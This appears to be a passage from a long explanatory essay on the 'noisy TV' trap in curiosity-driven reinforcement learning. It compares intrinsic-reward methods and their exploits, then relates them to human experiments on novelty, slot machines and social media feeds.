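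However, the models may never fully agree. If each one trains on its own random sample of the pictures and moves a tenth of the way towards each picture, the variance between their predictions settles near 0.05 instead of zero. The resulting reward is small, but a fully learned room gives none. A lower learning rate would shrink this reward but also slow useful learning.

### Predicting a random network

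Random network distillation avoids predicting the future. The designer creates a target network T with random weights and never trains it. A second network P, the predictor, learns to copy T's output on the observations that the agent collects. The reward is the remaining error:

rⁱ = ‖P(x′) − T(x′)‖²

The error is small for familiar kinds of observation and large for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues, who introduced the method, wrote that it "obviates" error from randomness and from a model that lacks information or capacity. T always gives the same output for the same observation, and the designer can choose a T that the predictor is able to match.

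"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" acknowledges that its method depends on the predictor remaining imperfect. A sufficiently good predictor would copy the target network T on every input, and then nothing would look new. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, a predictor trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit made smaller errors on unseen examples of the other digit as that digit's share of the mixture grew. So ordinary training doesn't generalise so well that the reward disappears.

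The claim about randomness holds for a television with few pictures. With ten pictures, the predictor has only ten outputs to learn, and once it has learned them, the agent earns no more novelty reward from the television, however random the order. But a screen with 200 random black or white pixels can show 2²⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10⁶⁰. The agent will almost never see the same one twice, so it can keep earning novelty reward.

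Bhaskara and Wang ran the method both ways in their grid, where the noisy cells show random patterns of this kind. When the predictor received the pixels, the agent spent 22% of its time in the learnable half early in training and 1% at the end. Its forward model finished with an error of 6.84, almost as high as when the reward was raw prediction error. When the predictor received only the agent's row and column, the agent spent 53% of its late training in the learnable half, and the forward model's error was 2.22.

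The second version did well because its input contained no noise. A designer who doesn't know where the noise will be can't rely on choosing a noise-free input. Even with that input, the agent spent nearly half its time on cells with nothing to learn, because a rarely visited position earns the same reward whether or not its picture is predictable.

Noise also drew in an agent with random network distillation in a more ordinary maze. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a goal-conditioned agent, which is given the goal state and heads for states whose learned representations are similar to the goal's. The maze had four rooms, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. In the bottom-left room, one extra number in the observation took a new random value between 0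 and 11 at every step. The agent with random network distillation spent about two to four times as large a share of each episode in that room as the goal-conditioned agent did, and it continued to do so after it had found the goal.

The noise slowed the agents more than it reduced their success. Without it, the goal-conditioned agent reached the goal in 98% of attempts and the other agent in 90%. The noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%. The ratio of two to four reflects both the noise and a difference between the agents, because one of them is always looking for the goal. Comparing the same agent's time in that room with and without the noise would have better isolated the noise's effect.

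In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues observed that once their agent had collected all the extrinsic reward it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that the agent rarely experiences these moments because they are hard to reach, so the predictor stays bad at predicting them. If so, the agent was earning intrinsic reward for situations that stayed novel only because they were difficult to survive.

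### Counting the steps to a new view

Savinov and colleagues reward the agent for reaching observations that take effort to reach. They train a network on pairs of observations from the agent's history, so that it learns to estimate whether one is within k steps of the other. The agent stores observations from the current episode in a memory M and compares each new observation with all of them. The bonus is

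b = α(h − C(M, x′))

where C is close to 1 if the new observation is within reach of the memory and close to 0 if it isn't. The constant α sets the size of the bonus, and h is 0.5 when episodes have a fixed length. A familiar view therefore costs the agent α/2 and a distant one earns it α/2. Changing the channel earns nothing, because each new picture is only one step from the last view, however unpredictable it was.

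But the network has to learn that two unrelated pictures are neighbours. Hou and colleagues tested a later, related method, which rewards an observation for its estimated distance in time from stored ones. In their test, a picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The method never stopped favouring the random digit. This failure was observed in the later method, not in the one that Savinov and colleagues built.

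If C combined the comparisons by taking the highest value, a single mistake by the network could make a new place look familiar. Savinov and colleagues therefore use the 90th percentile, so an observation counts as familiar only if about a tenth of the memory is within reach of it.

An agent could circle a corridor 30k steps long until the episode ended and keep earning the full bonus. Once its stored observations are spread evenly around the loop, only about 7% of them (2k/30k) are within k steps of the agent in either direction, so the percentile is close to zero at every point on every lap. When the memory is full, new observations replace random old ones, which keeps the spread roughly even. This too is inferred from the formula, and it requires a large loop.

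### Subtracting the noise

If a designer could measure the irreducible part of the error, the simplest repair would be to subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with a forward model that also predicts how much the outcome will vary. In the notation that Hou and colleagues use for it, the reward is

rⁱ = ‖x′ − f(x, a)‖² − λΣ(x, a)

where Σ is the predicted variance and λ a weight. With λ = 1, the ten-picture television earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

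However, the agent has to learn Σ from experience, so every new source of noise earns reward until the estimate is accurate. In the digit test, this took about 400 steps. Until then, the random digits earned more reward than the predictable one, so an agent would have preferred them. Learning Progress Monitoring took about 150 steps and rewarded the two alike throughout. An agent that kept finding unfamiliar kinds of noise could presumably keep collecting this temporary reward, though the digit test had only one kind.

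Bhaskara and Wang reach a similar reward from a different starting point. Their ideal reward is the total improvement, after each training step, on everything the agent has seen so far. They show that without discounting this sum collapses, because most of the terms cancel. Each visit ends up contributing its error at the time of the visit minus the error that the model will make on it at the end of training. A small network, the critic, learns to estimate that final error:

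rⁱ = error − critic(x, a)

The critic only has to learn how wrong the model will be, which is easier than learning what will happen. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400 of 35,000. The forward model's final error on the learnable cells was 1.86, the lowest of the methods in the comparison, and the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in those cells. An agent given the true amount of noise from the start had a final error of 1.74 and spent 95% of its last 5,000 steps there. So the critic provided much of the possible benefit, at least in this grid, which is the only environment where Bhaskara and Wang tested it.

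They describe the method as self-correcting. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward stays high, the agent keeps coming back, and the extra visits correct the estimate. But if the critic overestimates the noise in a learnable cell, the reward there is close to zero, so the agent has little reason to return and collect the data that would correct the estimate. The critic makes this mistake early on, because it learns from the errors of a forward model that has barely started training. Its noise estimate for the learnable cells rose for about the first 500 steps. The agent made 30% of its moves at random, which probably helped it recover.

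Bhaskara and Wang replace negative rewards with zero to avoid punishing the agent for noisy estimates, but this creates another weakness because positive and negative fluctuations no longer cancel. If the true noise level is 1 and the error is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the agent earns 0 or 0.5, and averages 0.25 per step without learning anything. The problem doesn't appear in their grid because predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives the same error on every random pattern.

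### The repairs in the same valley

Hou and colleagues tested several of these rewards on the car in the valley, with and without the control that replaces its observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the valley each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without the noise control | With it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
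| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage. But its coverage with the noise control varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, that its lead over ensemble disagreement could be luck. Without the noise control, ensemble disagreement clearly covered more than Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent that subtracted estimated noise explored so little even in the quiet version that noise can't have been its only problem. The researchers also compared their own method with others that they may have tuned less carefully.

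Their other results also favor Learning Progress Monitoring. In the three-room maze, which has 2,176 possible states, the agent using it visited an average of about 1,348 across the versions with and without noise, 95 more than the runner-up. It also reached a meaningful score in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. These tests are decent evidence that rewarding averaged progress resists noise better than the alternatives, but they provide much less evidence about exploits that don't involve noise.

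### Forgetting and relearning

In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, one agent earned a reward of 1/√N for entering a cell it had visited N times. It spent 59% of its late training in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the random mover, yet its forward model finished with an error of 5.59, more than twice the random mover's. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time the agent spent on noisy cells, but the random mover spent more time on those. A possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that training the forward model on one observation at a time let new updates overwrite what it had learned earlier, and that the agent's route made this worse.

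An agent might also earn reward by making its forward model forget, as in the earlier example of a model so small that learning room A erases room B, and the reverse. Each visit lowers the error in the visited room from 1 to 0 and raises the error in the other from 0 to 1. After a thousand visits, an agent that alternates between the rooms has a model that knows one room, just as it did after the first visit. What it has earned depends on the reward:

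| Reward | Earned per visit while alternating |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 |
| One-step improvement in the room visited | 1 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1 |
| Improvement on everything seen so far | 1 and 0 in turn |
| Schmidhuber's change in expected error | 0 |
| Improvement on both rooms, each counted once | 0 |

The critic does not help because it learns from the error that remains after each training step. That error is always 0, so the critic treats all of the error before the step as learnable.

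In the fourth row, even improvement on the agent's whole history, the ideal that the critic was meant to approximate, rewards forgetting and relearning. This is more surprising, since that measure ought to penalise forgetting. On the third visit, the history contains two visits to A and one to B, so relearning A counts twice and forgetting B counts once, for a reward of 2 − 1 = 1. On the fourth visit each room counts twice, so the reward is 2 − 2 = 0. On the fifth it is 3 − 2 = 1. The agent averages half a point per visit for as long as it continues, because each return adds another copy of the room to the history just before the agent relearns it.

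Schmidhuber's reward does better because the confidence module learns that the error on arrival is always 1, and an expected error that never changes produces no reward. If the agent found a way to make the expected error rise and fall, each rise would subtract the reward that the previous fall had added, since he counts "positive or negative changes". Learning Progress Monitoring has the same protection as long as the designer keeps its negative values. If the designer replaces them with zero, the agent still gains reward from each fall but no longer loses any when the error rises.

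His paper also sketches an alternative without the protection. A network learns the average change that training makes to the forward model's prediction in each situation, and the reward is the size of that average. Random pictures on a television change the prediction in all directions, so the average change is close to zero. But every return to room A shifts the prediction back towards A, so an agent that alternates between rooms would keep earning reward.

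None of the tests described here has shown an agent forgetting in order to relearn. The exploit requires a model that forgets quickly and a policy that discovers the cycle of forgetting and relearning. Many programs make quick forgetting less likely by storing old observations and training the model on them again, as Hou and colleagues do with their forward model. But if the program discards the oldest observations, storage would only lengthen the cycle the agent needs.

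### An endless supply of easy patterns

An agent can keep earning curiosity rewards without forgetting anything if there is always something new and pointless to learn. For example, a television could have a vast number of channels, each always showing its own still picture. Nothing is random, and the agent can learn any channel in a few looks, but none of them helps it find the goal.

Suppose the forward model's error on a new channel starts at 1 and halves with each look. An agent rewarded for reducing that error can earn 0.5 per step by switching to a new channel every time. With γ = 0.99, doing this indefinitely is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The goal, 50 steps away, is worth 0.605, so once the rooms are familiar the agent prefers the channels for any β above about 0.012. The threshold was about 0.0067 with the noisy television, for an agent rewarded for raw error. The channels are therefore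 a weaker trap than noise, but the thresholds differ by less than a factor of two.

An exact measure of information gain wouldn't help, because the agent does gain information. If each of a million channels is equally likely to show any of ten pictures, the agent's initial uncertainty is a million times ln 10, or about 2.3 million nats. The total reward is still finite, but the agent has to look at all million channels to exhaust it.

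This exploit is still only theoretical for agents rewarded for learning progress. Bastankhah and colleagues observed something close to it with random network distillation. They added a dimension to their four-room maze that the agents could move along freely. The start and the goal both lay at zero on it, so moving along it never helped. After 300,000 steps, the agent with random network distillation had visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells, compared with about 40% for the goal-conditioned agent. Some of that extra exploration would be reasonable for an agent that doesn't know where the goal is, but the reward didn't favor useful novelty over useless novelty.

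### What would make a reward safe from its own agent

Most of these exploits work because the agent's behaviour determines what its progress is measured on. Suppose instead that the designer fixes a set of test situations in advance. Let Eₜ be the forward model's average error on them at time t, measured against fresh outcomes, and let the reward be the fall, Eₜ − Eₜ₊₁. The discounted total is then

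Σ γᵗ(Eₜ − Eₜ₊₁) = E₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗEₜ₊₁

The agent can't change E₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering its later errors, preferably soon, and keeping them low. If the test set includes a television, its noise adds the same amount to every E and cancels in the difference, as long as the designer averages over enough outcomes. Forgetting raises later errors and so reduces the agent's reward. Even a million channels earn the agent no reward unless the designer put them in the test set.

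The calculation has to keep the negative values, and the test has to be practical to run. Bhaskara and Wang point out that if the model is checked against the agent's whole history after every step, the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of steps. A run of 35,000 steps would need about 600 million predictions. Checking the model against a fixed sample of a few hundred situations would need far fewer.

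Choosing where the test situations come from is a harder problem. If they come from the agent's own experience, the agent can again influence what counts, as it did when each return to a room added another copy to its history. If the designer supplies them, the designer needs to know in advance what the environment contains and which parts matter, and curiosity was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A compromise might be to let the agent discover situations and have a separate process decide how much each one counts. The agent would then have to be able neither to influence that process nor to overwrite the number it produces.

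## Slot machines, endless feeds and people who explore noise

People may also get stuck exploring noise, and they can't rewrite their curiosity the way a designer can rewrite an agent's curiosity reward. When OpenAI described the noisy-TV problem in 2018, it compared the stuck agent to "a gambler at a slot machine attracted to chance outcomes". Both keep pressing a button for results they can't predict, but the gambler may be doing it for the money, whereas the agent gets no extrinsic reward for changing the channel.

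The comparison between people and curiosity-driven agents would be literal if unpredictability itself attracted people. Casino gambling is a poor test of this because its random outcomes also determine the payouts. A better test would offer people a known route to a reward and a source of randomness that never leads to one, then record how often they leave the route.

### Fifty pictures without a prize

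Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, ran an experiment close to this. Each participant saw a picture on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. The pictures formed a hidden map of 61 states:

- Six pictures formed a path to the goals. At each one, a single disk led a step forward.
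- Two pictures were dead ends. A wrong click on the path led to one of them, and the way out led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty pictures formed a random region, which participants could enter from the fourth picture on the path. Inside it, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.
- Three pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

The random region worked like a television with an action that changes the channel. It contained no money, and participants could always leave with one click. The researchers made sure everyone saw it by assigning the random action to whichever disk a participant clicked first at the fourth picture.

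Participants knew the three goal pictures and their values, but not the map or the number of pictures. They had to reach any goal five times. After each success they returned to the first or second picture, and they received the value of every goal they reached. The last step of the path led to the same goal virtually every time, since the chance of reaching either of the others was around one in 100 million. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a value of 2, 3 or 4 francs for this goal. The final analysis included 21, 19 and 17 people in these groups, respectively.

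Once participants found their goal, they could return to it in about six clicks or look for a better one. When the known goal was worth less, they searched longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random region.

People in the 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth episode as in the second. Modirshanechi and colleagues took this as a sign of persistent attraction, because someone who had worked out the map should have lost interest. The evidence for a flat trend is modest, since the data were only 3.7 times as likely if search length had no trend as if it had one. With 21 people, a moderate rise or a slight fall is still possible, but the steep decline that learning should produce looks unlikely.

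The 2-franc group also had a good reason to search. Repeating the known route would earn them 10 francs in total, while finding the 4-franc goal straight after the first episode would have earned them 18. They knew that two better goals existed, and the random region was the part of the map they could be least sure they had fully seen. Seeing all 50 pictures takes over 200 random moves on average, and they hadn't been told there were 50. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was economically rational for this group to keep searching. They use "overexploration" to mean the amount of time people spent in the random region while searching.

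The 4-franc group is a cleaner test because these participants already knew they had found the best reward. They explored less than the others, but some still spent a noticeable part of their time in the random region. The hope of more money doesn't explain this. However, the payment didn't depend on speed, so a detour only took time, and the researchers suggest that people might behave differently if exploring took more time or effort.

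These results leave out six of the 63 participants. Two didn't finish, and the researchers excluded four others for apparent inattention because they took more than three times as many actions as their group's average after the first episode. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. Some may have been inattentive, but people absorbed in exploring the random region would look the same by this measure. If so, the published figures understate how strongly people can be attracted to noise when they have nothing to gain from it.

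### Did they know the way back?

A participant who had forgotten the route to the goal might also end up wandering among random pictures. To check this, Modirshanechi and colleagues gave participants a sheet of pictures at the end and asked them to draw the connections. The sheet showed the pictures from the path and the dead ends, one from the random region and one that had never appeared on the map.

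At least 75% of participants drew each link on the way from the dead ends to the end of the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route correctly. About 28% connected the fourth picture to the one from the random region. Half of these had never experienced that transition, so they had apparently understood that the random action could lead to any picture of that kind. Nobody connected the fourth picture to the one that had never appeared.

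Poor memory therefore does not obviously explain the detours. But participants took the test after the fifth success, and someone who could draw the route by then might have been less sure of it during the second episode. Nearly half of the participants also made at least one mistake on the route, so a few may really have been lost.

### New pictures or unpredictable ones

A person could enter the random region because its pictures are rare, because they are unpredictable, or because there is something to learn about how they follow one another. Modirshanechi and colleagues turned each motive into an intrinsic reward:

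novelty = −log p(s)

surprise = −log p(s′ | s, a)

information gain = KL(p before ‖ p after)

In the first formula, p(s) is how often picture s has come up so far. In the second, p(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability that disk a under picture s leads to picture s′, so the formula is the surprisal from which prediction-error curiosity derives. The third measures how much one more click changes those estimated probabilities.

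*Novelty is not surprise*, which reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, uses a missing fridge to distinguish novelty from surprise. Someone who comes home to find the fridge gone is surprised, and the kitchen also looks new to them. If they had known the fridge was going away for repair, the kitchen would look just as new, but they wouldn't be surprised.

In the random region, as with the ten-picture television, surprise stays high (log 50, or about 3.9, per random click) while information gain fades. Novelty also stays high, but because the region has so many pictures, not because they appear at random. Suppose someone spends half their time in the region and half outside it, spread evenly over the 50 pictures inside and the eight outside. Each random picture then makes up 1% of what they have seen and has a novelty of about 4.6, while each of the other eight makes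 up about 6% and has a novelty of about 2.8. A person who cared only about novelty and could move freely would keep favouring the random region until they had seen every picture equally often. By then they would be spending 50 of every 58 clicks there.

The researchers fitted a learning model for each of these rewards, and one with no intrinsic reward, to two-thirds of the participants, then tested how well each model predicted the choices of the rest. The novelty model best explained the choices of most participants, with the information-gain model second. The novelty model also came first in each of the three groups and reproduced 43 statistics of people's behaviour more closely than the other models did.

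Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, had also found that novelty explained exploration better than surprise, in a smaller experiment with 12 people and no random region. Seeking novelty helped there because the pictures near the goal were the ones people had seen least. Participants found the goal after 118 actions on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. The same tendency may have drawn people off the route in the later experiment.

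These results don't establish that human brains compute novelty. Each model with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the models as ways to summarise thousands of clicks, so the models may not reflect the real thought process. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of individual choices in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing, which leaves much of what people did unexplained.

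Novelty is also harder to tell from information gain than the formulas suggest. The map had 101 random actions (two at each of the 50 pictures, and one at the fourth picture on the path). Someone who treated each as a separate puzzle would still have a lot to learn after several hundred clicks, so their interest would fade slowly. However, when the researchers simulated 60 participants, each with a known motive, their method always identified the right motive.

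If novelty is the right account, the experiment supports the noisy-TV comparison less directly than it first appears to. Fifty pictures in a fixed order would have been just as rare as fifty in a random order, so a novelty-seeker would have found them just as attractive. People would then have been responding to the large supply of pictures, as in the earlier example of the million-channel television. The experiment had no fixed-order region for comparison. Modirshanechi and colleagues also note that their participants chose among fresh pictures rather than watching grey static, so the result doesn't show that static would hold anyone's attention.

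### People who follow their own progress

Other experiments suggest that people do keep track of whether they are learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game with four families of monsters. On every turn a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. The monsters' looks determined the food in three families, by rules of increasing difficulty, while in the fourth the food was random.

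Each player made 250 choices. The researchers compared two simple motives, the player's recent success rate with a family and learning progress, measured as the change in that success rate between the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses. Like agents with the corresponding rewards, a person who always picked the family with the lowest success rate would end up with the random monsters, while one who followed learning progress would leave them.

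A model that combined difficulty and progress fitted more than 70% of players better than a model using either alone. Following progress also seemed to make people less drawn to the noise. After about 80 choices, players who went mainly by difficulty began to choose the random family more often than the hardest learnable one. This didn't happen among players who went mainly by progress, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who went by difficulty. The researchers sorted people into these groups by their choices, so the difference doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

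The instructions also affected how often players chose the random family. Half of the players could do as they liked, and they chose it 23% of the time, close to the 25% expected from picking at random. The other half were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and that a test would follow. They chose the random family 37% of the time, even though it offered nothing to learn.

The players probably kept trying because the instructions implied that every family had a rule. A student who fails at one topic before an exam usually has good reason to work harder at it. These players also ended with slightly better scores overall, so the instruction helped them despite the wasted effort. They spent time on the noise because they had a goal and a false belief about it, and one sentence from the researchers correcting that belief would probably have been enough to stop them, whereas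 an agent can stay at a television without either the goal or the belief.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 participants played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters and got no reward for a correct guess. The first character's hiding places were widely scattered around a fairly stable centre, the second's were tightly clustered around a centre that often moved, and the third's were in between. People got better at finding the second and third characters but not the first.

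Players tended to stay with a character while their guesses were improving and leave when the improvement stopped. The effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in progress lowered the odds of leaving by about 12%. Expected progress and novelty both influenced whom they chose to play with next. Novelty had the larger influence, although it shrank as the game went on. At the end, players liked the noisiest character least.

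Babies seem to lose interest in noise too. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed sequences of events to seven- and eight-month-old infants and calculated the surprisal of each event. The infants were most likely to look away when an event's surprisal was very low or very high. An agent with prediction-error curiosity would have looked longest at the events with the highest surprisal.

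de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, used a task in which a shape vanished and reappeared in one of four places. Eight-month-olds looked longer when the reappearance carried more information about where the shape usually went, and an earlier study with the same task found that they looked away once there was little left to learn. Every sequence had a favourite place, though, where the shape turned up at least 60% of the time. The babies therefore never faced pure noise, and the task can't show what they would have done with it.

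Not every study has found that people follow progress. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (2014), adults chose among 64 games and then rated how much they had improved at some of them. The ratings were unrelated to which games they chose or how much they had actually improved. They correlated instead with average scores, so players seem to have confused being good at a game with getting better at it. Players improved only slightly, which left little progress to notice. Ratings also capture only what people can report, whereas Ten and colleagues inferred progress from the guesses themselves. *The Curious U* (2025) adds that the theory doesn't specify how a brain would compute progress and that researchers have proposed several methods, which makes the theory harder to refute.

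People avoided noisy monsters but returned to a random region of pictures. Feedback may help explain the difference, because the monster game told players every time they were wrong, which made noise feel like failure. In the random region nobody had to predict anything, so an unexpected picture was just a new picture. In de Boer and colleagues' infant task, one shape moved randomly between the same four places, so there was almost nothing new to see. People may tire of unpredictability fairly quickly but of new things much more slowly. An experiment could test this by varying the randomness of the pictures' order separately from the number of pictures.

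*Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026) contrasts people's response to novelty, which rises and then falls as things get stranger, with many artificial curiosity rewards, which keep rising with prediction error. On this view, people have a built-in limit that designers have to add to agents. The results from the random region suggest that this limit doesn't protect people from a long supply of mildly new things.

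### How a slot machine pays

A slot machine pays on a variable-ratio schedule, so a reward arrives after an unpredictable number of presses. *Digital Slot Machines* (Voinea, Marin and Vică, 2024) compares slot machines with social media. It reports the view among psychologists that such intermittent rewards can build habits more effectively than predictable ones, whether or not the person gains overall.

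Part of the reason may be that an unpredictable schedule makes it harder to notice that rewards have stopped. Suppose one machine pays on exactly every tenth press and another pays with a probability of 1/10 on each press. If the first machine breaks, a player can tell after ten unpaid presses. The second machine, when working, still produces ten losses in a row 35% of the time, and a losing run has to reach about 44 presses before its probability falls below 1%. A sensible learner would therefore keep pressing for longer on the second machine. The 2-franc group was in a similar position, since no number of failed searches could prove that the better goals were out of reach.

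This explains why people persist when they don't know the odds, but not why they would play at odds they know to be bad. If a machine costs 1 franc per spin and pays 9 francs one time in ten, the player loses 0.10 francs per spin on average. An agent that learned only from money would try the machine, find this out and stop. Its wins would be better than it expected and its losses slightly worse, and over time these differences would cancel out.

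Now add curiosity. With the odds known, seeing whether a spin wins or loses has an average surprisal of about 0.33, and this never falls. The value of one spin is then

−0.10 + 0.33β

where β is again the weight on curiosity, so the agent keeps playing if β is above about 0.31. A gambler of this kind would fit OpenAI's comparison exactly, because the unpredictability would be what kept them at a losing machine. But other motives could produce the same behaviour. A gambler may overestimate the odds, value a large win at more than its price, or want to win back what they have lost.

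*Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* (2025) describes curiosity as an inborn tendency to seek out random reinforcement schedules, which would make gambling a form of curiosity. Its example is young cats that play with captured prey for hours when they aren't hungry. But the paper doesn't test the idea, and an explanation based on learning progress fits the example at least as well. Unlike a gambler at a slot machine, a cat catching mice can improve with practice, because a mouse's movements are partly predictable.

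The brain's chemistry also gives some reason to distinguish gambling from curiosity. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, respond to slot-machine wins, and people often cite this as the mechanism the two share. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. In the midbrain areas it discusses, dopamine neurons in general tend to respond to an unpredicted reward, but only some of them respond to something new. There is little direct evidence that surprise alone activates them. In one experiment, a rare smell made mice turn and investigate but did not activate their dopamine neurons. So an unpredictable payout and an unpredictable picture seem to have overlapping but different effects.

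Slot machines also produce near misses, which a television doesn't. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols with the third just off the line. Near misses are common even on a fair machine. If each of three reels stops on the jackpot symbol one time in ten, all three show it once in 1,000 spins on average, while exactly two show it 27 times. If the spins are independent, a near miss doesn't help predict the next spin.

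An agent with prediction-error curiosity gets more reward from a near miss than from an ordinary loss only because near misses are rarer. It would get the same reward from any equally rare combination, however far from winning. An agent that tracked its own progress could be more vulnerable, because coming close is a sign of improvement in a game of skill. The players of the 64 games were bad at judging whether they had improved, and progress measured over a few attempts is unreliable in any case. When someone guesses blindly in the monster game, their success rate will often rise or fall by 25 percentage points between the first half of 15 guesses and the second. It is at least plausible that near misses exploit a sense of progress that usually serves people well, which would make the slot machine more like a trap for curiosity that rewards progress than for curiosity that rewards prediction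 error.

Gamblers don't always play to win. Voinea and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Timms and Spurrett, mention entertainment and the wish to enter a state of flow, in which a person is fully absorbed in what they are doing. A steady rhythm of spins may matter more to a player who wants that absorption than the result of any one spin. In this respect, the player would be more like Olds's rats, which got the same current for every press, than like an agent that values each outcome for being unexpected.

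### Feeds that respond to the person watching

Modirshanechi and colleagues see their random region as a model of "endless scrolling" on social media, where people keep looking for new videos although they have better things to do. They single out the 4-franc group, who knew the way to the best reward and still went back for more pictures. The comparison is reasonable, though limited. In both cases an easy action brings up something new, and there is no last item to signal when to stop.

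Voinea and colleagues prefer to compare the feed with a slot machine. They distinguish between content rewards, which are posts that catch a person's attention, and social rewards, such as likes, shares and comments. Both arrive irregularly. Most posts are dull, but the next one might be interesting, and a new picture might get two likes or two hundred.

The evidence that social media works like a slot machine is strongest for social rewards. Voinea and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts from over 4,000 people and concluded that behaviour on social media follows the principles of reward maximisation. They also cite findings that people who receive more likes engage more, and that people spend more time on a platform just after posting, apparently to see the response. But likes come from other people, so in the terms used for agents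 they are an extrinsic reward, like money. These studies show that people learn from approval, but they provide little evidence about why someone scrolls through strangers' videos for an hour without posting anything.

Content rewards matter more for that, and curiosity is a better candidate explanation for them. According to Voinea and colleagues, posts that hold people's attention usually violate their expectations and so provoke a strong emotion, such as anger or awe. This is close to a reward for prediction error, although the emotion may explain much of the effect, since a random string of letters also violates expectations and people don't share it.

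A feed also differs from a noisy television because an algorithm chooses each item by predicting what this particular person will respond to. The television in the maze showed the same mixture of pictures whether the agent watched or not. Boredom normally ends a curious person's interest in a source, but when someone tires of cooking videos and stops responding to them, the algorithm can use that information to show something else. It can even return to cooking a month later, because things regain some of their novelty as people forget them.

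Voinea and colleagues write that these algorithms are designed to maximise engagement, not addiction as such. Engagement is a score computed from a user's moment-to-moment actions, and it is used because it is easy to measure and goes along with advertising revenue. It is therefore a proxy, like prediction error, but it is the platform's proxy, and the platform still earns money if engagement rises while the user gets nothing worthwhile.

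For this reason they call both slot machines and social media "hostile scaffolds". A scaffold is anything outside a person that supports or steers their thinking, and it is hostile if it works against the user's interests for somebody else's benefit. They contrast this with a faulty GPS, which leads people astray by accident. Most noisy televisions are like the faulty GPS in that nobody benefits from the trap, as when sticky actions kept an agent stepping between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

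It is less clear whether a feed is hostile to a given user. Voinea and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends a lot on how the person uses the feed, and that some people resist the temptations and get what they came for. Unlike random channels, which contain nothing an agent can use at the goal, a feed can contain news, a friend's message or instructions for fixing a tap. A person who scrolls for ten minutes may have learned something, and an observer can't tell from the time alone whether they were exploring or captured.

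People can also disapprove of what they do. In surveys cited by Voinea and colleagues, 36% of American teenagers and 32% of adults said they spend too much time on social media. Other research they cite found that people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day and that 64% of users regretted their use. A curious agent has nothing comparable to regret, because it judges what it does by the reward the television provides.

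However, regret doesn't reliably lead people to stop. The apps that people regretted most also tended to be the ones they spent the most time on. People may be unable to act on their own judgement, but heavy use also gives them more to regret, and the figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Roughly two-thirds of respondents in these surveys did not say that they spend too much time online, which suggests that feeds don't trap everyone.

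### Which comparisons hold

| Feature | Noisy TV | Slot machine | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes stay unpredictable | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| New things keep appearing | Only with many pictures | Hardly | Yes |
| Main reward | Prediction error | Money, perhaps also suspense or absorption | New content and other people's approval |
| Something useful to learn | No | No, once the player knows the odds | Sometimes |
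| Adjusts to the individual | No | No, in the simple machine described above | Yes |
| Someone profits from the time spent | No | The casino | The platform |
| The user can disapprove and leave | No | Yes, though some find it very hard | Yes, though some find it very hard |

OpenAI's comparison with a gambler describes the behaviour well but probably gets the cause wrong for most gamblers, because it leaves out the money. A researcher could test this by replacing the coins with worthless tokens. Players who carried on as before would be responding to chance itself, as the agent does. An agent that learned only from extrinsic reward would be a better model of those who lost interest, since they had been playing for the payout.

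The comparison between feeds and slot machines is strongest for people who post and then check for likes. It is weaker for people who only scroll, since they have no stake to lose and sometimes find what they were looking for. Unlike the noisy TV, both feeds and slot machines are run by businesses with a reason to keep the person there.

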